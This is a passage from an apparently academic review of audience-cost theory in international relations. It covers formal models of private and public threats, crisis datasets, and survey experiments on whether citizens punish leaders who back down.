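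In older models, the target could only yield or stand firm. In Trager's model, it can also prepare by arming, mobilising or finding an ally, and may then attack first. Targets have often done such things. In November 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. Japan believed the American threats but would not comply, and it attacked Pearl Harbor. After Kennedy and Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to stir up trouble elsewhere in the world and tie down American resources.

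A bluffer in this model risks harm from the target's reaction instead of an audience cost. In one of Trager's simulations, the target initially believes there is a 14 percent chance that the threatener is willing to fight over the issue. Only 46 percent of possible threateners make the threat, because the others would suffer too much from a war. All those willing to fight are among the 46 percent, so the target's estimate rises to about 31 percent if it receives a threat and falls to zero if it does not. The target yields to a threat 66 percent of the time and otherwise prepares and goes to war. It never yields without a threat.

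A belief of 31 percent is still low, and most of these threats are bluffs. The threat works because most targets would lose a lot in a war. It also differs from a threat backed by audience costs. A resolved leader who carries out a threat avoids the domestic penalty but still has to face an enemy that has armed.

For a threat to be informative, the target's reaction must be neither too mild nor too severe. If preparing does the target no good, every government threatens because it has nothing to fear from doing so, and the target learns nothing. The same happens if the target is very likely to yield. If the target is very likely to resist, even resolved governments stay quiet, because a warning would only help it prepare. Trager's example is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. If Israel had first demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied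 its air defences.

Between these extremes, the simulated threateners sort themselves by resolve:

- The most resolved attack without warning.
- Those a little less resolved threaten and carry out the threat.
- The next group bluffs.
- The least resolved say nothing.

Surprise attacks of this kind cause what Trager calls diplomatically avoidable wars, in which the target would have given way if the attacker had threatened it. The attacker stays silent because it can't know this beforehand. This reverses the usual problem, in which weak governments imitate strong ones.

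A threat conveys more when the target seems more likely to resist. In the simulations, when the target looks fairly likely to resist, a threat raises its belief from 14 to 49 percent, though few governments dare to send one. When the target looks more likely to yield, threats are common and raise the belief only to 26 percent, but the probability of war drops to 4 percent, compared with 14 percent when no communication is possible. If the target looks even more likely to yield, threats become so common that some targets would ignore them and not prepare. Threateners would then have even less to fear, and the probability of war returns to 14 percent.

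Even under favourable conditions, private threats may communicate nothing. Every game of this kind has another equilibrium in which the target treats all messages as noise, so the threatener has no reason to choose its words carefully. Trager finds this outcome less plausible, because it requires weak governments to send threats that they would regret if anyone believed them. He suggests settling the question case by case, by checking the documents for signs that leaders' beliefs changed after a threat.

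Trager has also described ways for a private message to convey information without any breach in relations. In his *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, costless signals can be very informative when two issues are in dispute. If the threatener has to give ground on one issue to press the other, it has a reason to be honest about its priority, because naming the wrong one could mean losing what it wants most.

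The size of a demand may also reveal a government's resolve, according to Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*. In a hypothetical case, the target accepts a demand for 40 with probability 0.9 and a demand for 70 with probability 0.5, and a refusal means war. War is worth 30 to a resolved government and −30 to a less resolved one. The resolved government expects 39 from the small demand and 50 from the large one, so it makes the large one. The less resolved government expects 33 and 20, so it makes the small one. The target can therefore infer resolve from the demand alone.

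For private threats to work in Trager's model, both sides must gain from avoiding war, and a larger demand must be less likely to succeed even when the threat behind it is credible. Fearon's bargaining game did not meet the first condition, because the defender got no more from peace than from fighting and so had no reason to moderate its claims.

### Secrets as hostages

A secret message also gives its recipient something to publish. Keren Yarhi-Milo developed this idea in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, a 2013 article on secret reassurance. A leader who secretly promises restraint to an adversary may face an outcry from allies or from hard-liners at home if the promise comes out. The adversary has little reason to reveal the promise while the leader keeps it, but good reason to do so if he breaks it. A leader who intends to cheat would therefore be reluctant to make such a promise.

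*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) also explains how a state can reassure another without a public gesture, but in its model the cost comes from hiding hostile plans. Officials who plan aggression have to talk to one another, and outsiders may notice. A government can reduce that risk by monitoring its staff and restricting who talks to whom, but doing so makes the policy less effective. If a government would find it hard to prevent such leaks, the absence of any sign of hostility is therefore reassuring.

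Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be hostile or benign, and hostile planning comes to light six times in ten. If nothing comes to light, the probability that the rival is hostile falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If the rival's government is so closed that hostile planning comes to light only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 0.47. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914.

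Both arguments concern promises of good behaviour, and they extend only partly to threats. A target that receives a private threat can publish it, which exposes the threatener to an audience cost. A target that intends to yield is unlikely to do this, since it would publicise its own humiliation, but one that intends to resist might do it to win sympathy or allies. A bluffer who meets resistance would then face an expected audience cost of *ea* rather than *a*, where *e* is the chance that a resisting target publishes the threat. With an audience cost of 6 and a one-in-three chance of exposure, the expected cost is 2, which is enough to deter bluffs only for small prizes.

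Exposing a private threat is risky for the target as well, because it binds the threatener more tightly and so makes war more likely if the target keeps resisting. A cautious target may therefore prefer to say nothing. The threatener can also deny having made the threat, unless the target can produce a document or a witness.

Yoder and Spaniel's reasoning implies that a private threat can be less credible when the target can see well into the government making it. A government that means to fight has to plan for it, so a target that finds no planning has grounds to think the threat is a bluff. An intercepted order to prepare for war would have the opposite effect, and might persuade the target more than the envoy's warning.

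## Crisis records: do democracies' threats succeed more often?

Historical records don't show how large a leader's audience costs were, so scholars first tested the theory by comparing kinds of government. Fearon had suggested that democratic leaders incur larger audience costs because they cannot control whether voters punish them. If he was right, democratic leaders should bluff less, and targets, knowing this, should resist their threats less often. The opposite result was also plausible, because voters and legislatures make it harder for a democracy to go to war, and a target that expects a democracy to hesitate has more reason to resist.

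### Early support

Most of the tests used one of two large datasets. The Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) project lists cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Its researchers also record whether the target responded with military action of its own, which they call reciprocation. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project lists episodes in which a state faced a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond, and a heightened risk of fighting.

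In *Audience costs and interstate crises*, Partell and Palmer (1999) combined data on militarised disputes, political institutions and national capabilities. They found strong support for Fearon's model in general, but not for its prediction about military power, because relative capabilities tended to affect how crises ended. Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf studied the ICB crises of 1918 to 1994 and also found that democracies had the advantage.

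Schultz (2001), in *Selective threats, effective threats*, derived two predictions from the idea that open politics makes it hard to deceive a rival. Democracies should make fewer military challenges, because they have fewer chances to bluff, and targets should resist those challenges less often. Measuring resistance by reciprocation in the MID data, he found that targets did resist democracies less often.

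This pattern fits audience costs, but it fits Schultz's own mechanism of endorsement by an opposition party equally well.

### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Weeks argued that such comparisons did not distinguish autocrats who answer to nobody from those whose colleagues can remove them. In a personalist regime, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the ruler controls the security services and hands out the top posts. Colleagues who plot against him risk prison, and they would probably lose their positions if he fell. In single-party and military regimes, officials usually rise through the party or the army and can outlast the leader. Members of Argentina's junta removed three of their leaders between 1976 and 1983, and when Khrushchev fell in 1964, nearly all the other top Soviet officials kept their posts.

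Weeks analyzed 1,582 disputes from 1946 to 1999, controlling for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake. She estimated that in a typical dispute over policy, the target resists a threat from a stable democracy about 27 percent of the time. The figure was about the same for single-party states and for monarchies in which an extended family shares power. It was 48 percent for personalist regimes, 44 percent for new democracies and about 37 percent for military regimes, though the difference between military regimes and stable democracies could be due to chance. Democracies had seemed more credible than autocracies because the autocratic average included the personalist rulers and the unstable regimes.

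The result for single-party states counts against Schultz's mechanism as a full explanation, since these states have no legal opposition to endorse a threat. Weeks considered whether targets resist personalist rulers because such rulers need their armies at home to stay in power and so have more to lose from war. She thought this unlikely because these rulers can largely ignore casualties, but a count of reciprocated disputes cannot show whether she was right.

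Philip Potter and Matthew Baum argued in 2014 that voters can constrain leaders more in some democracies than in others, depending on electoral institutions and access to the media.

### Few real threats in the data

These studies share a measurement problem. Many militarised disputes involve no demand. They include airspace violations, exchanges of fire between border guards and, as Weeks later discussed with Dara Kay Cohen, quarrels over fishing trawlers. If a coastguard seizes a foreign trawler and the owner's government sends no warships, the case appears in the MID data as a challenge that the target did not resist, although nobody made a threat. The ICB crises are usually more serious, but they also include cases without a coercive threat, such as American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's surprise invasion of the South in 1950.

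Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, assembled a dataset of 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that a target change something material and threatened force if it refused. Even under generous matching rules, only 6.6 percent of the militarised disputes and 27 percent of the crises from the same years matched one of these episodes. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, concluded that the older datasets of disputes and crises contained few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. When they repeated the test with the new data, they found no link between regime type and success.

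Sechser's simple comparisons give an idea of the numbers. Success here means that the target complied in full without being forced to.

| Condition | Success rate when true | Success rate when false |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener is a democracy | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| The threatener spends more on its military than the target | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| The threatener has nuclear weapons and the target does not | 18.2% | 45.8% |
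| The threatener mobilised or displayed force | 50.0% | 12.5% |

The first row includes only 65 democratic episodes, so a real democratic advantage of up to about 12 percentage points would still fall within the usual 95 percent margin, though a very large one would not. Democracies were slightly more common among the threateners (36 percent) than among the world's governments in those years (32 percent), which is hard to reconcile with Schultz's prediction that they would make fewer challenges.

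Gibler, Miller and Little found a more basic problem in the data. *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* reports their five-year check of the MID cases against the historical record. It recommends dropping 251 cases, more than a tenth of the total, and making major changes to another 234, such as a different year or different participants. The corrections made little difference to research on what starts disputes, but they substantially changed the results of a study of reciprocation. A 2017 analysis of recoded disputes found no differences between regimes in how often their targets reciprocate. If that is correct, both the democratic advantage and Weeks's result for personalist rulers disappear.

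The MID project's researchers accepted much of this criticism. In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), they agreed with about 76 percent of the recommended deletions and mergers but disputed some of the reported reversals. In a later rejoinder, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, they defended replications in which the changes barely affected the core findings of two published studies. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2024) presents a replacement dataset that corrects thousands of errors.

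### How a real cost can leave no trace

In Sechser's table, threats by nuclear-armed states succeed less often, but this does not necessarily mean that nuclear weapons weaken threats. Sechser suggests that targets resist strong states because giving in to one would damage their reputations more. Strong states may also fail more often because governments choose when to make threats, and a strong state may attempt demands that a weak one would never risk. Such choices produce the selection effect, and *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) explains how it can hide the punishment for backing down.

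Suppose that 200 leaders each have an opportunity to bluff in public. Half have strict audiences, and bluffing and then backing down would cut their chance of staying in office from 80 percent to 40 percent. The other half have indifferent audiences, and backing down would not affect their chance of staying in office. The leaders with strict audiences foresee the punishment and don't bluff. The other 100 bluff, and 50 of them back down when the target resists. Of these 50, 40 stay in office. A researcher who compares them with the leaders who made no threat finds that 80 percent of both groups stayed in office and concludes that audiences don't punish retreat. The researcher misses the penalty because the leaders who faced it never bluffed.

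Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note that some researchers have therefore called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Michael Tomz's survey experiments avoid the difficulty by asking citizens about hypothetical retreats.

Counting how often targets resist was meant to get around the selection effect, because it does not require anyone to observe a punishment. But leaders also choose which disputes to enter. Suppose that democracies' threats work 60 percent of the time in easy disputes and 40 percent in hard ones, while other governments' threats work 50 and 30 percent of the time. If democracies' greater credibility leads them to make 80 of every 100 threats in hard disputes, they succeed 44 times. If other governments make only 20 of every 100 threats in hard disputes, they succeed 46 times. These overall rates would look much like those in the first row of Sechser's table, despite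 democracies' ten-point advantage in both kinds of dispute.

The bias can also favor democracies. They seldom have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to escalate, so they are freer to choose the crises in which they make threats. They might then meet less resistance simply because their disputes are easier.

### Estimating costs that nobody observes

Researchers can address the selection effect by modeling the choices that hide audience costs. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang (2015) applied a model of a single crisis to data from 1919 to 1939. They found that leaders of all kinds face audience costs, and that in highly democratic states these costs can be large enough to make war preferable to concession. However, their method assumed that audience costs vary linearly with a country's democracy score.

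Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped that assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each country. In their model, two countries are at peace, in crisis or at war each month. Each chooses a peaceful, threatening or warlike action without knowing what the other will choose, and the more hostile choice sets the level of conflict for the next month. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps the dispute going. Both countries look ahead, so they consider the chance of having to back down when deciding whether to start a dispute.

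The researchers fitted this game to 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. They estimated the audience costs that made the observed behaviour most likely, relying mainly on how often each country started disputes and how often it backed down. A country might rarely start disputes because its audience costs are large and it fears being trapped, or because they are small and its opponents are not afraid of it. The researchers needed the model to separate such possibilities, because it requires each country's behaviour to make sense given what the other was likely to do.

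Every country's estimate pointed to a penalty for backing down. Democracies had larger audience costs on average, but the correlation between these costs and the usual democracy score was only 0.18. If the estimates are right, democracy is such a crude stand-in for audience costs that comparing democracies with other states could miss even a strong effect. A free press and a directly elected leader were associated with larger costs, and having a rival state with smaller ones. South Korea, Israel and India all had moderate costs by the standards of democracies. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in such countries give their leaders more leeway to avoid a costly war. This would mean that public threats bind leaders less in some of the most dangerous relationships.

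They then calculated what would happen in each pair if one country's audience cost rose slightly. That country would back down less often in 78 percent of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75 percent. Contrary to several earlier studies, the country would start more disputes in 81 percent of cases, because it could expect its threats to work. Its opponent would start fewer disputes in 84 percent of cases, and this deterrent effect dominates in their results.

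The effect of higher audience costs on peace varies between pairs of countries. By their estimates, raising both North and South Korea's audience costs by about two units would increase the long-run probability of peace between them by 8 percentage points. Raising Lebanon's by one unit would lower the probability of peace with Israel by 10 points. Each side would start fewer disputes, but the disputes would last longer because Lebanon would find it harder to stop.

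These percentages describe the fitted model, and several assumptions carry them:

- Each country has one audience cost for all its disputes over 15 years, whether the issue is trivial or vital and whoever is in office, and the cost does not grow during a crisis as Fearon's does.
- Both countries in a dispute can incur the cost, including one that never made a threat.
- Every government values a benefit next month at 0.9 of the same benefit now. At that rate, a benefit a year away is worth only about 0.28 of its present value, which seems low for leaders who are weighing a lasting peace.
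- Each pair stays in the same pattern of mutual expectations throughout, although the game often allows several.

The largest difficulty is that Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco define the cost without saying why a country dislikes being the first to de-escalate. Its government may fear punishment at home, but it may also worry about its reputation abroad or about military exposure, which their controls may not fully account for. Their estimates are good evidence that states incur a cost for backing down first, but weaker evidence that citizens impose it.

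### Comparing governments rather than channels

Audience-cost theory is about the difference between public and private threats. Comparing democracies' threats with those of autocracies tests the theory only indirectly, because both kinds of government can threaten either way.

Roseanne McManus came closer by studying what American presidents said in public during disputes. She found support for audience costs, but also that a public threat's credibility depends on the threatener's military strength, the hawkishness of domestic politicians who could block action, and the leader's security in office. The finding about security fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which leaders who could easily lose office have the most to fear from backing down. Secure leaders may be more credible because they are better able to carry out their threats. Her evidence does not show what the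 same presidents would have achieved by making the same threats privately.

Sechser's dataset does not record whether a threat was public. More than 90 percent of its episodes left some trace in the news of the time, but it also includes a few private threats, such as Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis. Private threats that failed are more likely to have become known than those that succeeded, because a crisis or a war usually followed. Cases in which a target quietly gave way to a secret warning, as in Kurizaki's model, may be missing from all of these datasets.

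## Survey experiments: do citizens punish leaders who back down?

The crisis records suggest that governments dislike being the first to back down, but they cannot show that voters are the reason. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested voters' reactions with experiments in online opinion surveys of the American public. Every respondent read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out. In another, the president threatened to send the military to push the invader out if the attack continued. In both versions, the attack continued and the president sent no troops. Respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation.

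The president who made the empty threat did 16 percentage points worse. Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, its motive, its military strength and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis. The penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions and throughout the population, and was largest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

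The selection effect does not arise here, because only some respondents, chosen at random, read about an empty threat. Random assignment also makes the groups alike on average, with similar shares of Republicans, veterans and habitual critics of the president, so a large gap in ratings must come from the difference between the stories. A poll taken after a real retreat offers no such comparison, since nobody knows what the same public would have thought if the president had made no threat.

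Tomz also found that the penalty grew with escalation, but only once fighting had started. A president who added a show of force to the threat and then backed down before any fighting faced no larger penalty than one who had only made a verbal threat. In Fearon's theory, by contrast, audience costs build up before fighting begins.

Tomz then asked the people who disapproved to explain why, and 72 percent objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The share falls to 61 percent if we exclude those who also thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most were worried about their country's reputation for resolve, and a minority simply disliked dishonesty. However, people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and later researchers tested the motives by changing the story.

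### Two penalties in one number

Unlike the first president in Tomz's experiment, the second both threatened war and broke a promise. A citizen who dislikes military threats would think less of the second president whether or not troops followed. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) therefore divides the penalty into an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, and a belligerence cost, for threatening force at all.

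Separating the belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost required a third story, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. The belligerence cost is the drop in approval from staying out to carrying out the threat, and the inconsistency cost is the further drop from carrying out the threat to backing down. On a seven-point scale, approval was 1.36 points lower for a president who backed down than for one who stayed out. Belligerence accounted for 0.56 of this and inconsistency for 0.80.

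If those figures are right, about two-fifths of the apparent audience cost is a penalty that the leader cannot avoid by carrying out the threat. It works more like a sunk cost than like tied hands. It can still discourage bluffing, but it gives a leader who has already made a threat no reason to carry it out. The measure is imperfect because the leader in the third story both threatens force and uses it, so some respondents may be judging the intervention more than the threat.

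Respondents may also infer from a threat that the small country matters to the United States, since the president was ready to fight for it, and so see its conquest as a greater loss. Tomz told respondents what American interests were at stake, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### The same experiment in seven democracies

Almost all of the early evidence came from Americans. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues (2025) repeated a version of Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, democracies that differ in military spending and in how long they have been democratic. They surveyed about 3,000 attentive people in each country in late January and early February 2023. The scenario did not mention the leader's party. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made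 it harder to report only favorable results.

Among the 14,183 people who read one of the two stories, respondents rated the leader 0.66 points lower for backing down than for staying out. The effect was statistically significant in every country and ranged from 0.29 points in India to 0.91 in Germany. The pooled effect is about half of Kertzer and Brutger's 1.36, which came from 451 Americans and had a margin of error more than twice as wide. The new estimate for the United States alone is 0.64. Indian respondents rated the leader highly in every version of the story, averaging 5.4 points against 4.4 for the whole sample. The small Indian penalty may therefore partly reflect approval of the leader whatever he or she did.

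The table splits each country's penalty as Kertzer and Brutger did. A minus sign means the leader lost approval. The first two columns add up to the third, apart from rounding.

| Country | Threatened and fought, compared with staying out (belligerence) | Backed down, compared with fighting (inconsistency) | Backed down, compared with staying out (audience cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
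| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

People in all seven countries punished inconsistency. Belligerence lowered the leader's approval in Germany and Israel, raised it in India, Nigeria and the United States, and made no clear difference in Brazil or Japan. Kertzer and Brutger's American respondents, by contrast, had punished belligerence. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues speculate that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular with Americans by 2023, and that Israelis saw little reason to join a distant dispute when they had security problems of their own.

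The audience-cost column matters for a leader's decision to bluff, and the inconsistency column for whether a leader who has met resistance will retreat or fight. In Israel, a leader would lose 0.75 points for a failed threat, but after making the threat, fighting would be only 0.20 points better than retreating. Voters would therefore discourage the bluff but do little to stop the leader from retreating. In Nigeria, a leader would lose less for a failed bluff, 0.52 points, but fighting would be nearly two points better than retreating. A foreign government that knew only the total penalty would misjudge both leaders.

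Kertzer and Brutger had found that doves punish belligerence and hawks reward it, and the larger study confirmed this. The researchers scored each person's hawkishness from 1 to 5. They estimated that the most dovish respondents rated a leader who threatened and fought about half a point below one who stayed out, while the most hawkish rated that leader 0.9 points higher. Hawks were also harder on retreat. The most dovish respondents rated a leader who backed down about 0.4 points below one who fought, and the most hawkish rated that leader about 1.35 points lower. These two differences largely cancel out, so the total audience cost varied little with hawkishness.

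Other survey experiments help explain the split. Both camps care about their country's reputation, but hawks fear that inconsistency will damage it, and doves are equally worried about damage from belligerence and intervention. The same public threat should therefore commit a leader with hawkish supporters more firmly than one with dovish supporters, even if polls showed that both would lose the same amount of support by backing down.

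### Breaking a promise to stay out

Leaders also break promises not to fight. After the attack on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln repeated that he did not intend to invade Virginia, but by the end of June he was summoning war councils to authorize an attack there. If citizens object to inconsistency itself, they should punish leaders for this too. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) on 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept close to Tomz's wording but let the president break a commitment either to fight or to stay out, with or without a reason.

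| What the president first said | What the president then did | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would send troops if the attack continued | Sent none | 29% |
| Would send troops if the attack continued | Sent none, after receiving new information | 65% |
| Would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, after receiving new information | 51% |

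A president who backed out of a threat did 22 points worse than one who stayed out as promised. A president who entered a war after promising to stay out did 12 points worse than one who entered as threatened. Each comparison holds the final outcome constant, so the difference should reflect the broken commitment. Levy and colleagues concluded that the public values consistency whichever course the leader first chose.

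In these experiments, though, the comparison president announces that the country will stay out and then does so, so part of the gap may be a reward for keeping a promise. A president who had said nothing might have scored differently.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), by other researchers, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reproduced only half of the result. Respondents again punished the president for backing out of a threat, but they supported a president who entered a war after promising to stay out as much as one who had behaved consistently. Both leaders broke their word, so a general dislike of inconsistency cannot explain the difference. Levy and colleagues had already noticed an asymmetry and suggested that people may hear a promise to stay out as a promise to stay out for now. Their respondents were also more likely to assume that a president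 who entered a war had learned something new.

Another possibility is that citizens are judging the leader's competence. Smith's model, in which only weak leaders break threats, predicts this. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Sambanis argued that the stories in earlier experiments mix up incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Nomikos wrote that citizens care more about a leader's apparent competence than about the nation's reputation, and that existing research overestimates audience costs.

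Levy and colleagues' follow-up questions do not clearly show why approval fell. Backing out of a threat raised the share of people who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points. It had a similar effect on the shares who thought that American reputation had suffered and that other countries would be less likely to believe the United States in future. Because these opinions moved together, it is hard to tell which of them caused the drop in approval. A president who backed into a war lost about as much credibility, but the share who thought that president incompetent rose by only 8 points, and approval fell about half as much as it did after backing out. This suggests that competence, along with credibility, is part of the explanation.

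Reactions to new information are stronger evidence that citizens judge more than whether leaders' actions match their words. A president who backs out of a threat after receiving new information is as inconsistent as one who does so without giving a reason, yet approval was 65 percent for the first and 29 percent for the second.

### Excuses

A leader can try to persuade the public to forgive a retreat, whereas Schelling's house buyer could not easily bribe a crowd of bettors to cancel their bets. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2012. When their story included new information that justified the retreat, 39 percent approved of a president who threatened and then backed down, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved. The difference could have been due to chance, but the penalty for backing down had disappeared. In Levy and colleagues' version, the president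 who backed down did 14 points better than one who stayed out, a statistically significant difference.

Both teams made the president's retreat easy to justify. Respondents read that the president had received new information showing that intervention was against American interests, and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues later tested the new information and the expert agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the information slightly more. Few real retreats come with such clear support. An opposition party would ask what the information was and why the president had not had it before making the threat.

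A president's own explanation may not be enough to reduce the penalty for backing down. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Vavreck told some respondents that the president had explained the retreat by saying that force was not in American interests at the time and that the United States would use diplomatic pressure instead. The explanation didn't reduce the penalty.

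Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested a similar excuse and got a different result. They ran their experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and identified the leader as either Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the punishment by saying that the retreat was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this excuse.

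The excuses affect the credibility of threats as well as the leader's popularity. If a leader can make up a reason for backing down that voters will accept, a public threat commits the leader only weakly, and a target that knows this should discount it. The target can also supply the reason. If it offers a small concession or opens talks, the threatener can point to changed circumstances, and a retreat then looks more like good judgement. A target that fears the other leader's voters will trap it in a war would have good reason to do this.

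### Vague and specific threats

Leaders can also limit the penalty in advance by making vaguer threats. In an experiment with 10,400 Americans in 2006, Trager and Vavreck compared two threats against a government that was massing troops on a neighbour's border. One president said the United States would not tolerate an invasion, while the other said the US military would protect the smaller country. Both then stood aside as the invasion went ahead. Approval was 40 percent for a president who had stayed out from the start, 25 percent after the vague threat and 16 percent after the specific one.

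Vagueness therefore reduced the audience cost from 24 points to 15. This also filled part of a gap in Tomz's results by showing that presidents can raise audience costs through language alone, before any fighting. Leaders can build up these costs during a confrontation, as Fearon's model requires, by moving from general warnings to explicit commitments.

Vagueness seems to matter even more in nuclear threats. The United States has long refused to say whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that such hints create a "commitment trap", in which a president whose hint fails to deter an attack feels compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation. A later experiment tested whether American public opinion would create this trap. In the scenario, a fictional President Smith learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical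 attack. He then either announced only that the government had this intelligence, warned that "all military options will be on the table", or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa anyway, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president responded with either a nuclear or a conventional strike.

The 1,001 American respondents punished the president for answering an attack with conventional weapons after an explicit nuclear threat, but not after a vague warning. Those who had read the vague warning disapproved more if he used nuclear weapons than if he did not, so on this evidence the public wouldn't push a president into a nuclear strike. In a follow-up, 151 people rated nuclear use about equally likely after either threat, so people apparently understood the vague warning as a nuclear threat but treated only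 the explicit one as a promise.

This was a mild retreat, because the president still struck back. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that leaders can reduce the penalty for an unfulfilled threat by taking less drastic action, such as ordering air strikes or sanctions instead of a full invasion. The North Korea scenario suggests that a partial response can remove the penalty completely if the original threat was vague enough.

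### Retreat compared with a lost war

Slantchev doubted that retreat could be worse for a leader than war, and Tomz could not test this because the president in his experiment never went to war. Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment, with 2,500 registered voters in October 2008, that included every outcome in a standard crisis model. The president could stay out, obtain a concession, back down, or fight for a year and either win or lose. In both war scenarios, more than 4,000 American troops died.

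Approval was 24 percent for backing down, 35 percent for staying out, 40 percent for losing the war and 55 percent for winning it. A concession without war was the most popular outcome. After a specific threat, a president who cared only about approval would therefore rather fight and lose than retreat. Fearon's model requires this ordering, and it holds at least in a story that respondents could read in a minute. The public may react more strongly to four thousand funerals over a year of news than to four thousand deaths described in one sentence.

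The same figures give less support to the idea that audience costs prevent bluffing. A successful bluff would raise the president's approval from 35 percent to more than 55, while a failed one would lower it by 11 points. Under the bluffer's bet from Fearon's model, bluffing therefore raises approval on average if the target yields more than about 35 percent of the time. In Sechser's dataset, targets gave in fully to about four threats in ten, and at those odds a president who cared only about approval would bluff. This conclusion depends on the size of the penalty. If a failed bluff lowered approval by 24 points, as in Trager and Vavreck's first experiment, the target would have to yield more than about 55 percent of the time for bluffing to raise approval on average.

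The president's party made no clear difference to the basic penalty for backing down, but it affected how people judged war. When the president lost the war, 53 percent disapproved of a Republican and 34 percent of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters expect Republicans to be readier to use force, so they suspect that a Republican chose war too quickly and see a Democrat's war as more of a last resort. When the president stays out, voters are more suspicious of a Democrat. Among independents, 65 percent disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out and 23 percent of a Republican, though both groups were very small.

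Support from the opposition party helped most when it went against that party's reputation. When the president stayed out, support from Republicans in Congress raised approval of a Democrat by 9 points, but support from Democrats raised approval of a Republican by only 2. In Schultz's model, the opposition plays an important part in making threats credible, and these results suggest that voters judge its support by which party gives it. Across all outcomes combined, opposition support or criticism had no clear effect on approval.

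### From approval to office

A few points of approval in a survey may not matter much to a leader's career. Trager and Vavreck used approval as a proxy for what presidents want because it is closely related to their chances of re-election. Records of how long leaders stay in office give less support to the idea that crises affect their careers. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2004 that democratic leaders who stayed out of a crisis, or even won a war, did not last longer in office than those who lost a war. Selection may explain some of this, since leaders who choose to fight may be those whom a defeat would hurt least. Another possible reason is that few voters base their vote on foreign policy.

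Conditions in the experiments favor finding a penalty. Respondents read in a few lines exactly what the president threatened and how the threat failed, then rate the president immediately, with nothing else to consider. Real voters may have missed the threat or forgotten it by the next election, and they are also thinking about prices, jobs and scandals. Trager and Vavreck acknowledged that how people receive information in real politics could change their reactions.

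The stories also leave out most of the debate that would follow a real retreat. The president's party would say that the threat had achieved something or that critics wanted a pointless war. Trager and Vavreck varied what the opposition said but not what the president's allies said, and other research has found that criticism from a president's own party moves opinion more than criticism from the other side. The penalty might therefore be much smaller for a leader whose party is united and larger for one whose party is divided.

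These experiments compare a public threat with a public promise to stay out. None included a private threat that citizens learned of later, so they can't show how severely voters would punish a leader whose secret bluff leaked. The penalty for belligerence suggests that some citizens, especially doves, would object to the threat itself. Others might object to the secrecy.

Surveys of voters also don't measure how leaders expect voters to react. A president who wrongly believes that voters never forgive a retreat will still feel bound by a public threat, while one who expects them to accept a good excuse will not. The threatened government has to judge both the voters and the leader from abroad.

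## Survey experiments: do foreign observers believe public threats more than private ones?

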